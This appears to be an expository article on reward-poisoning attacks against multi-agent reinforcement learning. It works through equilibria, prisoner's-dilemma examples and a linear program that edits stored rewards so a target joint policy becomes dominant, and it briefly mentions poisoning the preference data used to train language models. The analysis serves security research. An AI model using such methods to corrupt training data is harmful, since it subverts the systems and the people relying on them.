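# Reward poisoning in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and meta-MDP models of attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards

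## What is reward poisoning, and what changes when several agents learn together?

Reward poisoning is an attack on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to learn which actions to take. The attacker changes the rewards that the agent receives or that are recorded in its data, so the agent learns behaviour that the attacker has chosen. The attack can work even if the learning algorithm runs as designed, because the agent is maximising false rewards.

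*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists game playing, robotics, autonomous driving, power systems, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models among the uses of reinforcement learning. In some of these settings, several agents learn together. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of an attacker interfering with traffic so that autonomous vehicles behave abnormally, or misinforming economic agents about the state of the economy so that they invest badly. Misleading several agents differs from misleading one because each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others do.

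### One learner

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use an MDP with two states, A and B, in which the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state. The reward is 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and the discount factor is 0.9.

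A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value function gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a starting state, and its Q function gives the same total when the agent takes some particular action first and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

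In the two-state example, staying for ever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Moving once and staying after that is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Staying is worth 1 more than moving in both states, so the optimal policy always stays. Every finite discounted MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it involves no randomising.

Rewards influence a learner's choices only through these Q values, so an attacker who wants the agent to keep moving must alter the rewards until moving has the higher Q value in both states. Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker can impose any target policy (the behaviour the attacker wants) by changing only the rewards, provided the victim estimates a finite MDP from records that cover every state and action. Against a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for continuous systems, the attacker can impose only those linear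 policies that are optimal for some admissible loss function.

Engineers also add rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, but they take care not to change the optimal policy. A poisoner wants to change the policy while altering the rewards as little as possible.

### Where the attacker gets in

An offline learner works from a fixed set of records of past states, actions and rewards, which an attacker edits before the learner sees them. An online learner gathers its data by acting, and the attacker intercepts and changes the signals between the agent and its environment. Each change also affects which data the agent collects next. A test-time attack disrupts the behavior of a trained policy without changing the policy itself. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pong, where the attacker alters a few pixels and the policy responds as if the game were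 in a different state, moving the paddle down when it should go up. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) demonstrated such attacks on four Atari games, against policies trained with three algorithms. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same threat model to groups, with an attacker who perturbs the observations of only a few compromised agents.

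Whether a training-time attack is offline or online affects what counts as success and how to measure the size of the attacker's changes. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) covers both. In an offline attack, the attacker wants the target policy to outperform every other policy by a set margin, and researchers commonly measure the attack's size by its largest single change. In an online attack, the victim may never settle on any policy, so Rakhsha and colleagues measure the share of steps on which its action differs from the target policy's, and they average the size of the changes over time.

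Most work on reward poisoning assumes an outside attacker. Wu and colleagues consider something like a central controller that can rewrite every agent's rewards and whose interests differ from the agents'. But an attacker can also be a participant, with no access to anyone's data or sensors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots that reliably beat strong victims while moving in ways that looked random and uncoordinated. The victims' policies were already fixed. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers attacks during training, in which the attacker controls a learner's peer and uses the peer's behaviour to steer the learner. This method is more limited than editing rewards. It is not always feasible, and deciding whether it is feasible in a given case is computationally hard.

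Attackers also differ in what they know. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a white-box attacker as one with full information about the environment. Their gray-box attacker knows neither the environment nor the agents' algorithms but has a target policy. Their black-box attacker has no target policy, only its own reward function that it wants the agents to maximise. Other papers make different assumptions. The black-box attacker in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* can use the victim's training simulator, which Liu and Lai's cannot, so readers learn little from being told only that an attack "works in the black-box setting". Rakhsha and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole MDP but not the learning algorithm, while the attacker in Ma and colleagues' work knows both the data and how the learner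 will process them.

The mathematics of reward poisoning was first developed for benign purposes. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) asked how an interested party, such as a teacher with a limited supply of gold stars, should add rewards to an agent's MDP to get the behavior it wants. Game theorists had already studied outsiders who promise payments to the players of a known one-shot game. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gave a linear program for inducing one pre-specified policy, which is essentially the target-policy attack. *Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009) extended the scheme to many agents in one environment, such as the visitors to a website, but only to agents who do not interact, since interacting agents must anticipate one another's strategies. Reward manipulation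 became established as a security problem a decade later, when *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) studied falsified costs and Ma and colleagues poisoned stored data. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (2021) then extended the work to players who learn a game by playing it repeatedly. In 2023, Wu and colleagues studied sequential games in the offline setting, and Liu and Lai studied them in the online setting. Later work models the attacker's own task as a decision process, the meta-MDP, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) extends poisoning to the human preference data from which developers train language models.

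### Several learners: games and equilibria

The multi-agent version of an MDP is the Markov game. In each state $s$ every agent $i$ picks its own action $a_i$. The joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$ determines the probabilities of the next state and gives each agent its own reward $R_i(s,\mathbf{a})$. Many papers on poisoning let the game run for a fixed number of steps $H$ without discounting, so that agent $i$'s Q function at step $h$ is

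$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) = R_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\, V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}(s'),$$

where $\pi$ now stands for the joint policy of all the agents. It is the single-agent formula with everyone's actions inside.

Wu's doctoral dissertation, *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games* (2024), gives an example of two farmers who share a pasture. Each can graze up to 15 sheep, and every sheep sells for $\sqrt{30 - a_1 - a_2}$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the numbers of sheep the two farmers graze. The price falls as they graze more sheep because each sheep gets less to eat. With 10 sheep each, both farmers earn about 31.6. If one farmer grazes 12 instead, that farmer earns 33.9 and the other's earnings drop to 28.3. Each farmer makes only one decision in this game. It would become a Markov game if one season's grazing affected how much grass grew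 in the next.

How many sheep a farmer should graze depends on what the neighbour does, so equilibria replace the optimal policy in the theory. Three kinds of equilibrium matter for poisoning.

In a **dominant strategy equilibrium**, each agent's action is its best one whatever the others do. Wu and colleagues use a strict version with a margin $\iota > 0$ that rules out ties. For every agent $i$, state $s$, step $h$, alternative action $a_i$ and combination $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ of the other agents' actions,

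$$Q^{\pi}_{i,h}\big(s,(\pi_{i,h}(s),\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; Q^{\pi}_{i,h}\big(s,(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big) + \iota.$$

A **Nash equilibrium** asks for less. The agents act independently, and no agent gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

$$V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s) = \max_{\pi_i'} V^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}_{i,1}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and state } s.$$

The pasture game has a Nash equilibrium in which each farmer keeps twelve sheep. Each farmer then earns 29.4, less than if both kept ten.

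A **coarse correlated equilibrium** lets the agents coordinate their actions through a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light. No agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow its own policy: $V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s) \ge \max_{\pi_i'} V^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}_{i,1}(s)$. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other joint policies.

Agents rarely compute an equilibrium outright. A common assumption is that they are no-regret learners. In a game that the agents play over and over for $T$ rounds, with $r_i$ as agent $i$'s payoff, the agent's regret compares what it earned with what its best fixed action would have earned against the same play by the others:

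$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(a_i, \mathbf{a}^t_{-i}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(a^t_i, \mathbf{a}^t_{-i}).$$

The agent is a no-regret learner if $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)/T$ goes to zero. In a Markov game, regret compares the agent's play with fixed policies instead of fixed actions. EXP3.P, the algorithm in Wu's experiments, keeps expected regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. When all players learn this way, their play averaged over time approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and a coarse correlated equilibrium in general. Wu notes that the definition is odd because regret doesn't account for how the other players would have reacted if the agent had really played one action throughout.

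### A prisoner's dilemma

A game with one state and two actions is enough to compare attacks. Each of two players can cooperate (C) or defect (D). The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a reward of 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It is strictly dominant, so (D,D) is the only equilibrium in any of the three senses. No-regret learners will learn to play it. Whenever a player cooperates, always defecting would have earned at least 1 more in that round, so the player's regret is at least the number of rounds in which it cooperated. With EXP3.P, the expected number of such rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$.

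Suppose the attacker's target is (C,C). Wu gives the same example with different numbers, in which a mafia wants both prisoners to keep silent. This target is hard to reach because both players initially have an incentive to defect, although cooperating leaves them better off, with 3 each instead of 1. The mathematics doesn't depend on whether the attacker's motives are good or bad.

Liu and Lai score an online attack with two totals. Write $r^t_i$ and $a^t_i$ for agent $i$'s true reward and chosen action at step $t$, $\tilde r^t_i$ and $\tilde a^t_i$ for what the attacker puts in their place, and $\pi^\dagger$ for the target policy. Then

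$$\text{Cost}(T) = \sum_{t,i} \Big( |\tilde r^t_i - r^t_i| + \mathbb{1}[\tilde a^t_i \ne a^t_i] \Big), \qquad \text{Loss}(T) = \sum_{t,i} \mathbb{1}\big[a^t_i \ne \pi^\dagger_i(s_t)\big].$$

The cost is the sum of the changes to rewards and the number of actions the attacker overrode. The loss counts how often an agent strayed from the target. Liu and Lai call an attack successful if its loss is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, and efficient if its cost is sublinear as well. Without an attack, the loss in the prisoner's dilemma is close to $2T$.

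### What is new with several learners

Suppose the attacker raises both payoffs at (C,C) from 3 to 6. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation, because it yields 6 and defection yields 5, so the target (C,C) becomes a Nash equilibrium. But defection is still the best reply to defection, so (D,D) remains an equilibrium too, and players who have mostly met defection can keep defecting. If the players do cooperate, the attacker must add 3 to each player's payoff, 6 in total, in every round.

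Games commonly have several equilibria. In the volunteer's dilemma, another of Wu's examples, each of three players would rather someone else did a necessary chore. There is one deterministic equilibrium for each player who might do it, and each player's payoff depends on which equilibrium is played. A single agent can also have several optimal policies, but they all have the same value. An attacker on a game must therefore remove the rival equilibria as well as create the wanted one. Liu and Lai show that even a unique Nash equilibrium is not enough, because existing algorithms are guaranteed to find only approximate equilibria. If the altered game has an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in which no agent ever plays the target, the agents may learn that one, and the attacker's loss then grows in proportion to $T$.

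The agents must also be able to find the target. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general games (PPAD-hard), and a correlated equilibrium may require coordination that the agents cannot manage. Some games have no deterministic equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose evenly at random. An attacker may therefore want to make a random joint policy the unique outcome. This is impossible with a single learner, because some deterministic policy is always at least as good.

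An agent's reward also depends on what the other agents do. Suppose the column player cooperates with probability $q$. The row player earns $3q$ on average from cooperating and $4q + 1$ from defecting. If $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the average payoff for defecting falls from 4.6 to 1.4, even though nobody has changed the game's payoffs. An agent that records only its own actions and rewards sees 3s and 0s after cooperating and 5s and 1s after defecting, and cannot tell why they vary. Wu and colleagues therefore specify what each agent can see in the data. In their main setting, each agent sees everyone's actions but only its own rewards.

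For the same reason, corrupting one agent's learning changes the environment of all the others. Suppose the attacker poisons only the row player's rewards, and the row player learns to cooperate. The column player's rewards are unchanged, but it now gains 2 by defecting instead of 1, so getting it to cooperate as well is harder. In other games, this effect could help the attacker. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* raises the possibility that conflicting goals among the victims make an attack easier.

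Finally, the number of joint actions is the product of the numbers of individual actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state, and twenty agents have more than a million. Chen and colleagues explain that under this "curse of multi-agency", learners that estimate the game by sampling every joint action need an amount of data proportional to the number of joint actions. Learners can avoid much of this burden by choosing their samples adaptively, but it is less clear that an attacker can. To make an action dominant, as the attack on stored records does, the attacker must make it the best choice against every combination of the other agents' actions. For one of twenty agents with two actions each, there are 524,288 such combinations in every state.

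## How can poisoned records make a chosen joint policy dominant?

In the offline attack that Wu and colleagues studied, the attacker edits the stored rewards so that each agent's target action looks dominant. An obvious shortcut is to take an attack designed for a single learner and run it on each agent in turn. A small game shows why this is a poor idea:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
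| **Row plays 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The target is (1,1). Each player earns 1 more from action 1 than from action 2, whatever the other player does. The target is already dominant, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything.

A single-agent attack ignores the other player's actions. In the row player's data, it sees only that action 1 yielded 3 or 1 and action 2 yielded 2 or 0, so which action looks better depends on how often each reward occurs. Suppose the data hold one record each of (1,1) and (2,2), and nine each of (1,2) and (2,1). Action 1 then averages 1.2 and action 2 averages 1.8, for both players. To give action 1 a lead of 0.1, the attacker has to shift ten of each player's rewards by 0.7, a total change of 14. This change is unnecessary if the agents see one another's actions, because they would have played (1,1) anyway.

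Attacking the agents separately can also do too little. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with (C,C) as the target, suppose the data hold nine records each of (C,C) and (D,D), and one each of (C,D) and (D,C). Cooperation averages 2.7 and defection 1.4, so a single-agent attack would leave the data unchanged. But agents who see the joint actions compare cooperating and defecting against the same move by the other player. They defect because defecting earns more against either move.

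### The one-shot problem

The attack is easiest to follow in a game with one state and one period. The dataset has $K$ records. Record $k$ holds a joint action $\mathbf{a}^{(k)}$ and one reward for each of the $n$ agents, $r^{0,(k)}$, which the attacker replaces with $r^{\dagger,(k)}$. Suppose for now that the learners take the average recorded reward for each joint action as its true payoff. If $N(\mathbf{a})$ is the number of records of joint action $\mathbf{a}$, the attacker's problem is

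$$\min_{r^\dagger}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|r_i^{0,(k)} - r_i^{\dagger,(k)}\big|$$

subject to

$$R_i^\dagger(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{N(\mathbf{a})}\sum_{k:\,\mathbf{a}^{(k)}=\mathbf{a}} r_i^{\dagger,(k)}, \qquad -b \le r_i^{\dagger,(k)} \le b,$$

$$R_i^\dagger(\pi_i^\dagger, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \;\ge\; R_i^\dagger(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) + \iota \quad \text{for every } i,\ \mathbf{a}_{-i} \text{ and } a_i \ne \pi_i^\dagger.$$

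The attacker minimises the total size of the changes. The first constraint reproduces the learners' averaging, and the second keeps every altered reward within the range that the learners know to be possible. The last constraint applies the dominance condition from the previous section to the payoffs that the learners infer.

The margin $\iota$ rules out ties and guarantees that there is a smallest change to the rewards that makes the attack succeed. If the target only had to be better by some positive amount, the attacker could always make the change a little smaller by halving the lead.

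This problem can be written as a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. Standard software solves such programs quickly. The absolute values in the objective are not linear, but the attacker can introduce an extra unknown $t$ for each reward, require $-t \le r^\dagger - r^0 \le t$, and minimise the sum of the $t$'s.

Now give the prisoner's dilemma ten records for each of its four joint actions, with $\iota = 0.1$ and rewards between $-10$ and $10$. Against a cooperator, the row player earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so the reward for cooperating must rise by 2.1, to 5.1. Against a defector, it earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the reward for cooperating must rise by 1.1. With ten records of each kind, this costs $10 \times (2.1 + 1.1) = 32$. The column player needs the same changes, so the total is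 64. The learners then infer this game:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 5.1, 5.1 | 1.1, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

No successful attack on these records can make a smaller total change to the rewards. Each of the four comparisons (two for each player) involves its own pair of payoffs, so no single edit can help with two of them. Other attacks make the same total change. For example, cutting a defector's reward from 5 to 2.9 changes it by 2.1, as does raising the cooperator's from 3 to 5.1.

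With three or more actions, raising the target action's reward is usually better than lowering the others, because one increase puts the target ahead of every alternative at once. Wu's rule for poisoning the payoffs of a one-shot game is to raise the target's reward as far as necessary and lower the others only where the target has reached the cap $b$. Wu notes that this pattern is an artifact of measuring the size of the attack by the sum of absolute changes.

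The rule doesn't hold when some joint actions are much rarer than others in the data. In the 20-record dataset above, where the players mostly matched each other, raising the payoff at (C,C) would mean editing nine records. The attacker can change the rewards less in total by editing the single record of (D,C), cutting the row player's reward from 5 to 2.9 and raising the column player's from 0 to 1.1, and making the mirror-image changes to the single record of (C,D). These two edits make cooperation dominant for both players, and the absolute changes in reward sum to 6.4.

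### Learners who allow for uncertainty

Two records should not have this much influence, and current offline algorithms do account for scarce data. Wu and colleagues model this with confidence intervals. The learners estimate each reward as before, but they accept as plausible any value within $\rho^R$ of the estimate. They also accept any transition distribution whose total difference from the estimated one is at most $\rho^P$. A game is plausible if all its rewards and transitions lie within these intervals. The intervals shrink as the number of records $N$ grows, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

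The attacker doesn't know which plausible game the learners will solve, so the target has to be dominant in all of them. In the one-shot case this means that the lowest plausible reward for the target action must exceed the highest plausible reward for every alternative:

$$R_i^\dagger(\pi_i^\dagger,\mathbf{a}_{-i}) - \rho^R \;\ge\; R_i^\dagger(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}) + \rho^R + \iota.$$

If $\rho^R$ is 0.5 for every joint action in the running example, the increases the attacker needs each grow by 1, from 2.1 and 1.1 to 3.1 and 2.1, and the total cost rises from 64 to 104.

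The attacker has to know the data and the widths of the intervals, but not the learning algorithm. If it overestimates the widths, the attack still works but requires larger changes to the rewards, as long as the allowed range of rewards permits them. Each agent can check from the records it sees that its target action is dominant, and it doesn't have to predict what the others will do.

Many offline algorithms adjust their value estimates directly instead of building a set of plausible games. For example, they may subtract a penalty from actions with few records. Wu proves that the attack also works on a broad class of these algorithms, provided the adjustment is no larger than the attacker's intervals allow for. The values that such an algorithm computes are then the equilibrium values of some plausible game, and after the attack the target is the only equilibrium of every plausible game.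 The existing algorithms that Wu had in mind were built for two-player zero-sum games. Wu knew of none with efficiency guarantees for the general games that the attack covers, but expected the same principle to apply there. The penalties guard against chance errors in honest data; learning methods meant to withstand edited data are discussed with the defences.

### Working backwards through several periods

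In a Markov game an agent's choice in period $h$ depends on its Q values, so uncertainty about later periods feeds into earlier ones. The attacker handles this by computing a lower bound $\underline{Q}$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}$ on each agent's Q values, starting from the last period $H$ and working backwards. In period $H$ there is no future, so the bounds are simply the lowest and highest plausible rewards. For earlier periods,

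$$\underline{Q}_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \min_{R} R \;+\; \min_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \underline{Q}_{i,h+1}\big(s',\pi^\dagger_{h+1}(s')\big),$$

$$\overline{Q}_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \max_{R} R \;+\; \max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \overline{Q}_{i,h+1}\big(s',\pi^\dagger_{h+1}(s')\big),$$

where $R$ and $P$ range over the plausible rewards and transition probabilities for that state and joint action. The attacker then requires, in every state and period,

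$$\underline{Q}_{i,h}\big(s,(\pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s),\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; \overline{Q}_{i,h}\big(s,(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big) + \iota.$$

A policy that meets this condition is the unique Markov perfect dominant strategy equilibrium of every plausible game. "Markov perfect" means that the target action is dominant in every state and period, including those the agents would never reach by following the target. The Q values are calculated as if everyone follows the target from the next period on. In the last period, an agent will follow the target if it avoids its own dominated actions. In earlier periods, it must also expect the other agents to avoid theirs later, which assumes somewhat more rationality.

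The maximum over $P$ is an obstacle to solving this as a linear program. The rewards that the attacker chooses determine $\overline{Q}$, and the worst-case probabilities depend on $\overline{Q}$ in turn, so the formula multiplies one unknown by another. Wu removes the product with linear programming duality, which turns a maximum into an equivalent minimum over new unknowns. If each estimated probability $\hat P(s')$ may be off by up to $\rho^P$ (which admits slightly more games than the original definition, so the attack remains valid), then

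$$\max_{P}\sum_{s'} P(s')\,\overline{Q}(s') \;=\; \min_{u,v \ge 0,\; w}\; \sum_{s'} \Big[\hat P(s')\,(u_{s'} - v_{s'}) + \rho^P (u_{s'} + v_{s'})\Big] + w$$

$$\text{subject to } u_{s'} - v_{s'} + w \ge \overline{Q}(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

On the right-hand side, $\overline{Q}$ appears only in a constraint, and no two unknowns are multiplied together. Any $u$, $v$ and $w$ that satisfy the constraint give a valid upper bound on the worst case, so the attacker can add them to the main program as unknowns and solve everything at once. The lower bound works the same way.

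The bounds are cautious, which can make the attack larger than it needs to be. Suppose the players of the running example play the prisoner's dilemma twice, with ten records for each joint action in each period and $\rho^R = 0.5$. Their first-period actions don't affect the second period, so in any single plausible game the future is worth the same after every first-period action and cancels out of the comparison. It would therefore be enough to change the rewards by a total of 104 in each period, or 208 in all. But the condition compares the lowest plausible future value after cooperating with the highest plausible future value after defecting. These differ by 1, so each first-period increase has to grow by another 1, and the total change rises to 248. In their conference slides, Wu and colleagues call the condition sufficient, because the exact set of plausible Q functions may be hard to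 compute. The linear program finds the smallest attack that meets this condition, and when there are several periods a smaller attack may exist.

### When the attack is possible

The guarantee requires full coverage, meaning that every joint action appears at least once in every state and period. The slides show a two-by-two game in which the four joint actions have 4, 10, 2 and 0 records, and the target is the one with none. Learners must assign a default value to a joint action with no records. If they assign the target the worst possible reward, $-b$, the attacker cannot raise it because there is no record to change. Similarly, the attacker cannot lower the value of a missing alternative if the learners assume it has the best possible reward, $b$. Wu proves that a single missing joint action can make the attack impossible against some learners.

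Coverage alone does not make the attack possible. The records must also be numerous enough for the intervals to be narrow. Wu and colleagues prove that a successful attack exists if

$$\iota \;\le\; 2b - (H+1)\,\rho^R_h(s,\mathbf{a}) \quad \text{for every } h, s \text{ and } \mathbf{a}.$$

The proof uses the most extreme attack, which sets an agent's reward to $b$ wherever it took its target action and to $-b$ everywhere else. Suppose every interval has half-width $\rho$. Following the target from period $h$ to the end is then worth at least $(H-h+1)(b-\rho)$. An agent that deviates in period $h$ gets at most $-b+\rho$ in that period and at most $b$ in each of the $H-h$ later periods, since the learners know that no reward exceeds $b$. The difference is at least $2b - (H-h+2)\rho$. This bound is smallest in the first period, where it equals $2b - (H+1)\rho$, and it must be at least $\iota$.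 Uncertainty about the transitions doesn't affect the comparison, because after this attack the target earns the same in every state, so it doesn't matter where an action leads.

For a standard choice of interval that holds with probability $1-\delta$, the condition becomes a minimum number of records for each joint action in each state and period:

$$N_h(s,\mathbf{a}) \;\ge\; \frac{4b^2 (H+1)^2 \log\!\big(H|S||A|/\delta\big)}{(2b-\iota)^2},$$

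where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of joint actions. In the running example, with $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 18 records for each joint action. If the game has ten periods instead of one, it gives 817 for each joint action in each period.

The example has only ten records for each joint action. Learners that used these intervals would treat any reward within 13.2 of the estimate as plausible. That margin exceeds the cap of 10, so the attacker could not guarantee anything. The cost of 64 therefore applies to learners that treat the averages as exact. But ten honest records could not convince the cautious learners that an action is dominant either, since even the most extreme data possible could not. Collecting more data lets them learn, but it also makes the attack possible.

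The number of records needed for full coverage grows exponentially with the number of agents. For every state and period, twenty agents with two actions each require at least 1,048,576 records, and the program has more than ten million dominance constraints. "Efficient" here means that the computation grows moderately with the size of the program, which also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Wu and colleagues report no experiments with this attack, and Wu's dissertation includes experiments only for the other attacks it covers. It is an open question how often the datasets used for multi-agent learning satisfy the coverage condition.

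### What it costs

The simplest bounds hold for every feasible attack. The cost is at least zero, which is all the attacker pays if the target is already dominant by the required margin in every plausible game. It is at most

$$\overline{N}\, H\, |S|\, n\, A^n\, 2b,$$

where $A$ is now the number of actions each agent has and $\overline{N}$ is the largest number of records for any joint action in any state and period. This is the price of moving every reward in the data across the whole permitted range. For the running example it comes to 1,600, which is 25 times the true cost.

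Wu and colleagues get much closer with what they call dominance gaps. The gap is the amount by which agent $i$'s target action falls short against one particular combination of the others' actions:

$$d_i(\mathbf{a}_{-i}) = \Big[\max_{a_i \ne \pi^\dagger_i}\big(\hat R_i(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}) + \rho^R\big) - \hat R_i(\pi^\dagger_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}) + \rho^R + \iota\Big]_+$$

Here $\hat R$ is the estimate from the original data, and the subscript $+$ means that negative numbers count as zero. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma are again 2.1 and 1.1 for each player, and they sum to 6.4. If no reward reaches the cap, the minimum cost of poisoning a one-shot game lies between this sum times the smallest number of records for any joint action and this sum times the largest. With ten records for each joint action, both bounds equal 64. With the lopsided 20-record dataset, the bounds are 6.4 and 57.6,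 and the minimum cost is 6.4.

When rewards do reach the cap, Wu's published formula adds an overflow term for the alternatives whose rewards the attacker has to lower, but this term counts part of the change twice. If the cap in the running example were exactly 5, the attacker would raise mutual cooperation from 3 to 5 and lower the defector's reward from 5 to 4.9. The total change in rewards would still be 64, but the formula gives a minimum of 66. The error is small, and the results below don't depend on it because the gaps alone are a valid lower bound.

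Over several periods, the total cost can be less than the sum of the costs for the separate periods, because future rewards can also give players a reason to follow the chosen policy. If cooperating in the first period led to a state worth 2.1 more to each player than the state that follows defection, the attacker would not have to change the first-period rewards for mutual cooperation. The only lower bound that holds for every Markov game is therefore the cost of poisoning the last period alone. A stronger bound applies when the learners cannot rule out that every action leads to every state with equal probability. Future rewards then don't help the attacker, so the total cost is at least the sum of the costs for the separate periods.

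Solving each period separately and then raising the target's own payoffs to $b$ in every state gives an upper bound on the attack cost. The raise makes all states equally valuable, so the periods no longer affect one another. The extra cost is at most $2bnH|S|\overline{N}$, plus a term for reward uncertainty that grows with $H^2$.

The most expensive case is a game in which the honest data say the opposite of what the attacker wants: each agent has always received $-b$ for its target action and $b$ for anything else. Every gap is then $2b + 2\rho + \iota$, and each of the $n$ agents has one gap for each of the $A^{n-1}$ combinations of the others' actions. If the same game recurs in every state and period, transitions are uniform and each joint action has at least $\underline{N}$ records, the attack costs at least

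$$\underline{N}\, H\, |S|\, n\, A^{n-1} (2b + 2\rho + \iota).$$

This bound is within a factor of about $A$ of the universal upper bound, so neither can improve by more than about that factor. The growth with $n$ also occurs in games that aren't contrived. For a one-shot game with payoffs drawn uniformly at random between $-b$ and $b$, Wu shows that the expected cost is at least $nA^{n-1}b/6$, even with one record for each joint action. This estimate is low because the proof uses $b/6$ for the average shortfall against a single random alternative, while the actual average is $b/3$.

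The lower bound grows exponentially with the number of agents, but so does any dataset that covers every joint action, since it holds at least $A^n$ records with $n$ rewards each. In the one-shot game that gives the lower bound, with equal numbers of records for each joint action, dividing the bound by the number of rewards in the data gives $(2b + 2\rho + \iota)/A$, which does not depend on the number of agents. The attacker therefore has to corrupt a roughly constant share of the dataset as it grows. If the edits have to escape notice, this constant share may be a bigger problem for the attacker than the total amount of corruption.

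Wu and colleagues attribute the exponential cost to how little they assume about the agents, namely that they avoid dominated actions. They took this assumption from *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011), where an outsider influences a game by promising payments to the players. In that setting, however, the outsider can pay little or nothing under the same assumption. In one example, two agents choose between a fast server and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6 and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4, but if they share a server, each gets half of that server's value. The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now dominant for agent 1 and the slow one for agent 2. Because they choose different servers, neither payment is due.

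A poisoner who wants the same outcome has to falsify the records of both collisions. With ten records for each joint action and a margin of 0.1, the gaps are 1.1 for agent 1 and 4.1 for agent 2, so the attack changes the recorded rewards by a total of 52.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that inducing a joint action by promises costs the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from it alone. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma this is $2 + 2 = 4$ each time the game is played, and with twenty players the sum has only twenty terms. A promise about a joint action that nobody plays costs nothing, but an edit to the record of such a joint action counts as much as any other edit, so the poisoner's total includes edits for every situation in which an agent might have doubts. To avoid most of these edits, an attacker has to assume more about how the agents will behave, for instance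 that they will play a Nash equilibrium if it is the only one, as in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023).

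## What does it take to install a Nash equilibrium instead?

An attacker who expects the agents to play a Nash equilibrium can falsify less. Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with ten records for each joint action, a margin of 0.1 and (C,C) as the target. The dominance attack makes cooperation better for both players against both of the other's moves, at a cost of 64. Suppose the attacker skips one of these four comparisons. It raises both players' rewards for mutual cooperation from 3 to 5.1 and the row player's reward for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 1.1, but it leaves the column player's reward for doing the same at 0. The learners then infer this game:

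| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 5.1, 5.1 | 1.1, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

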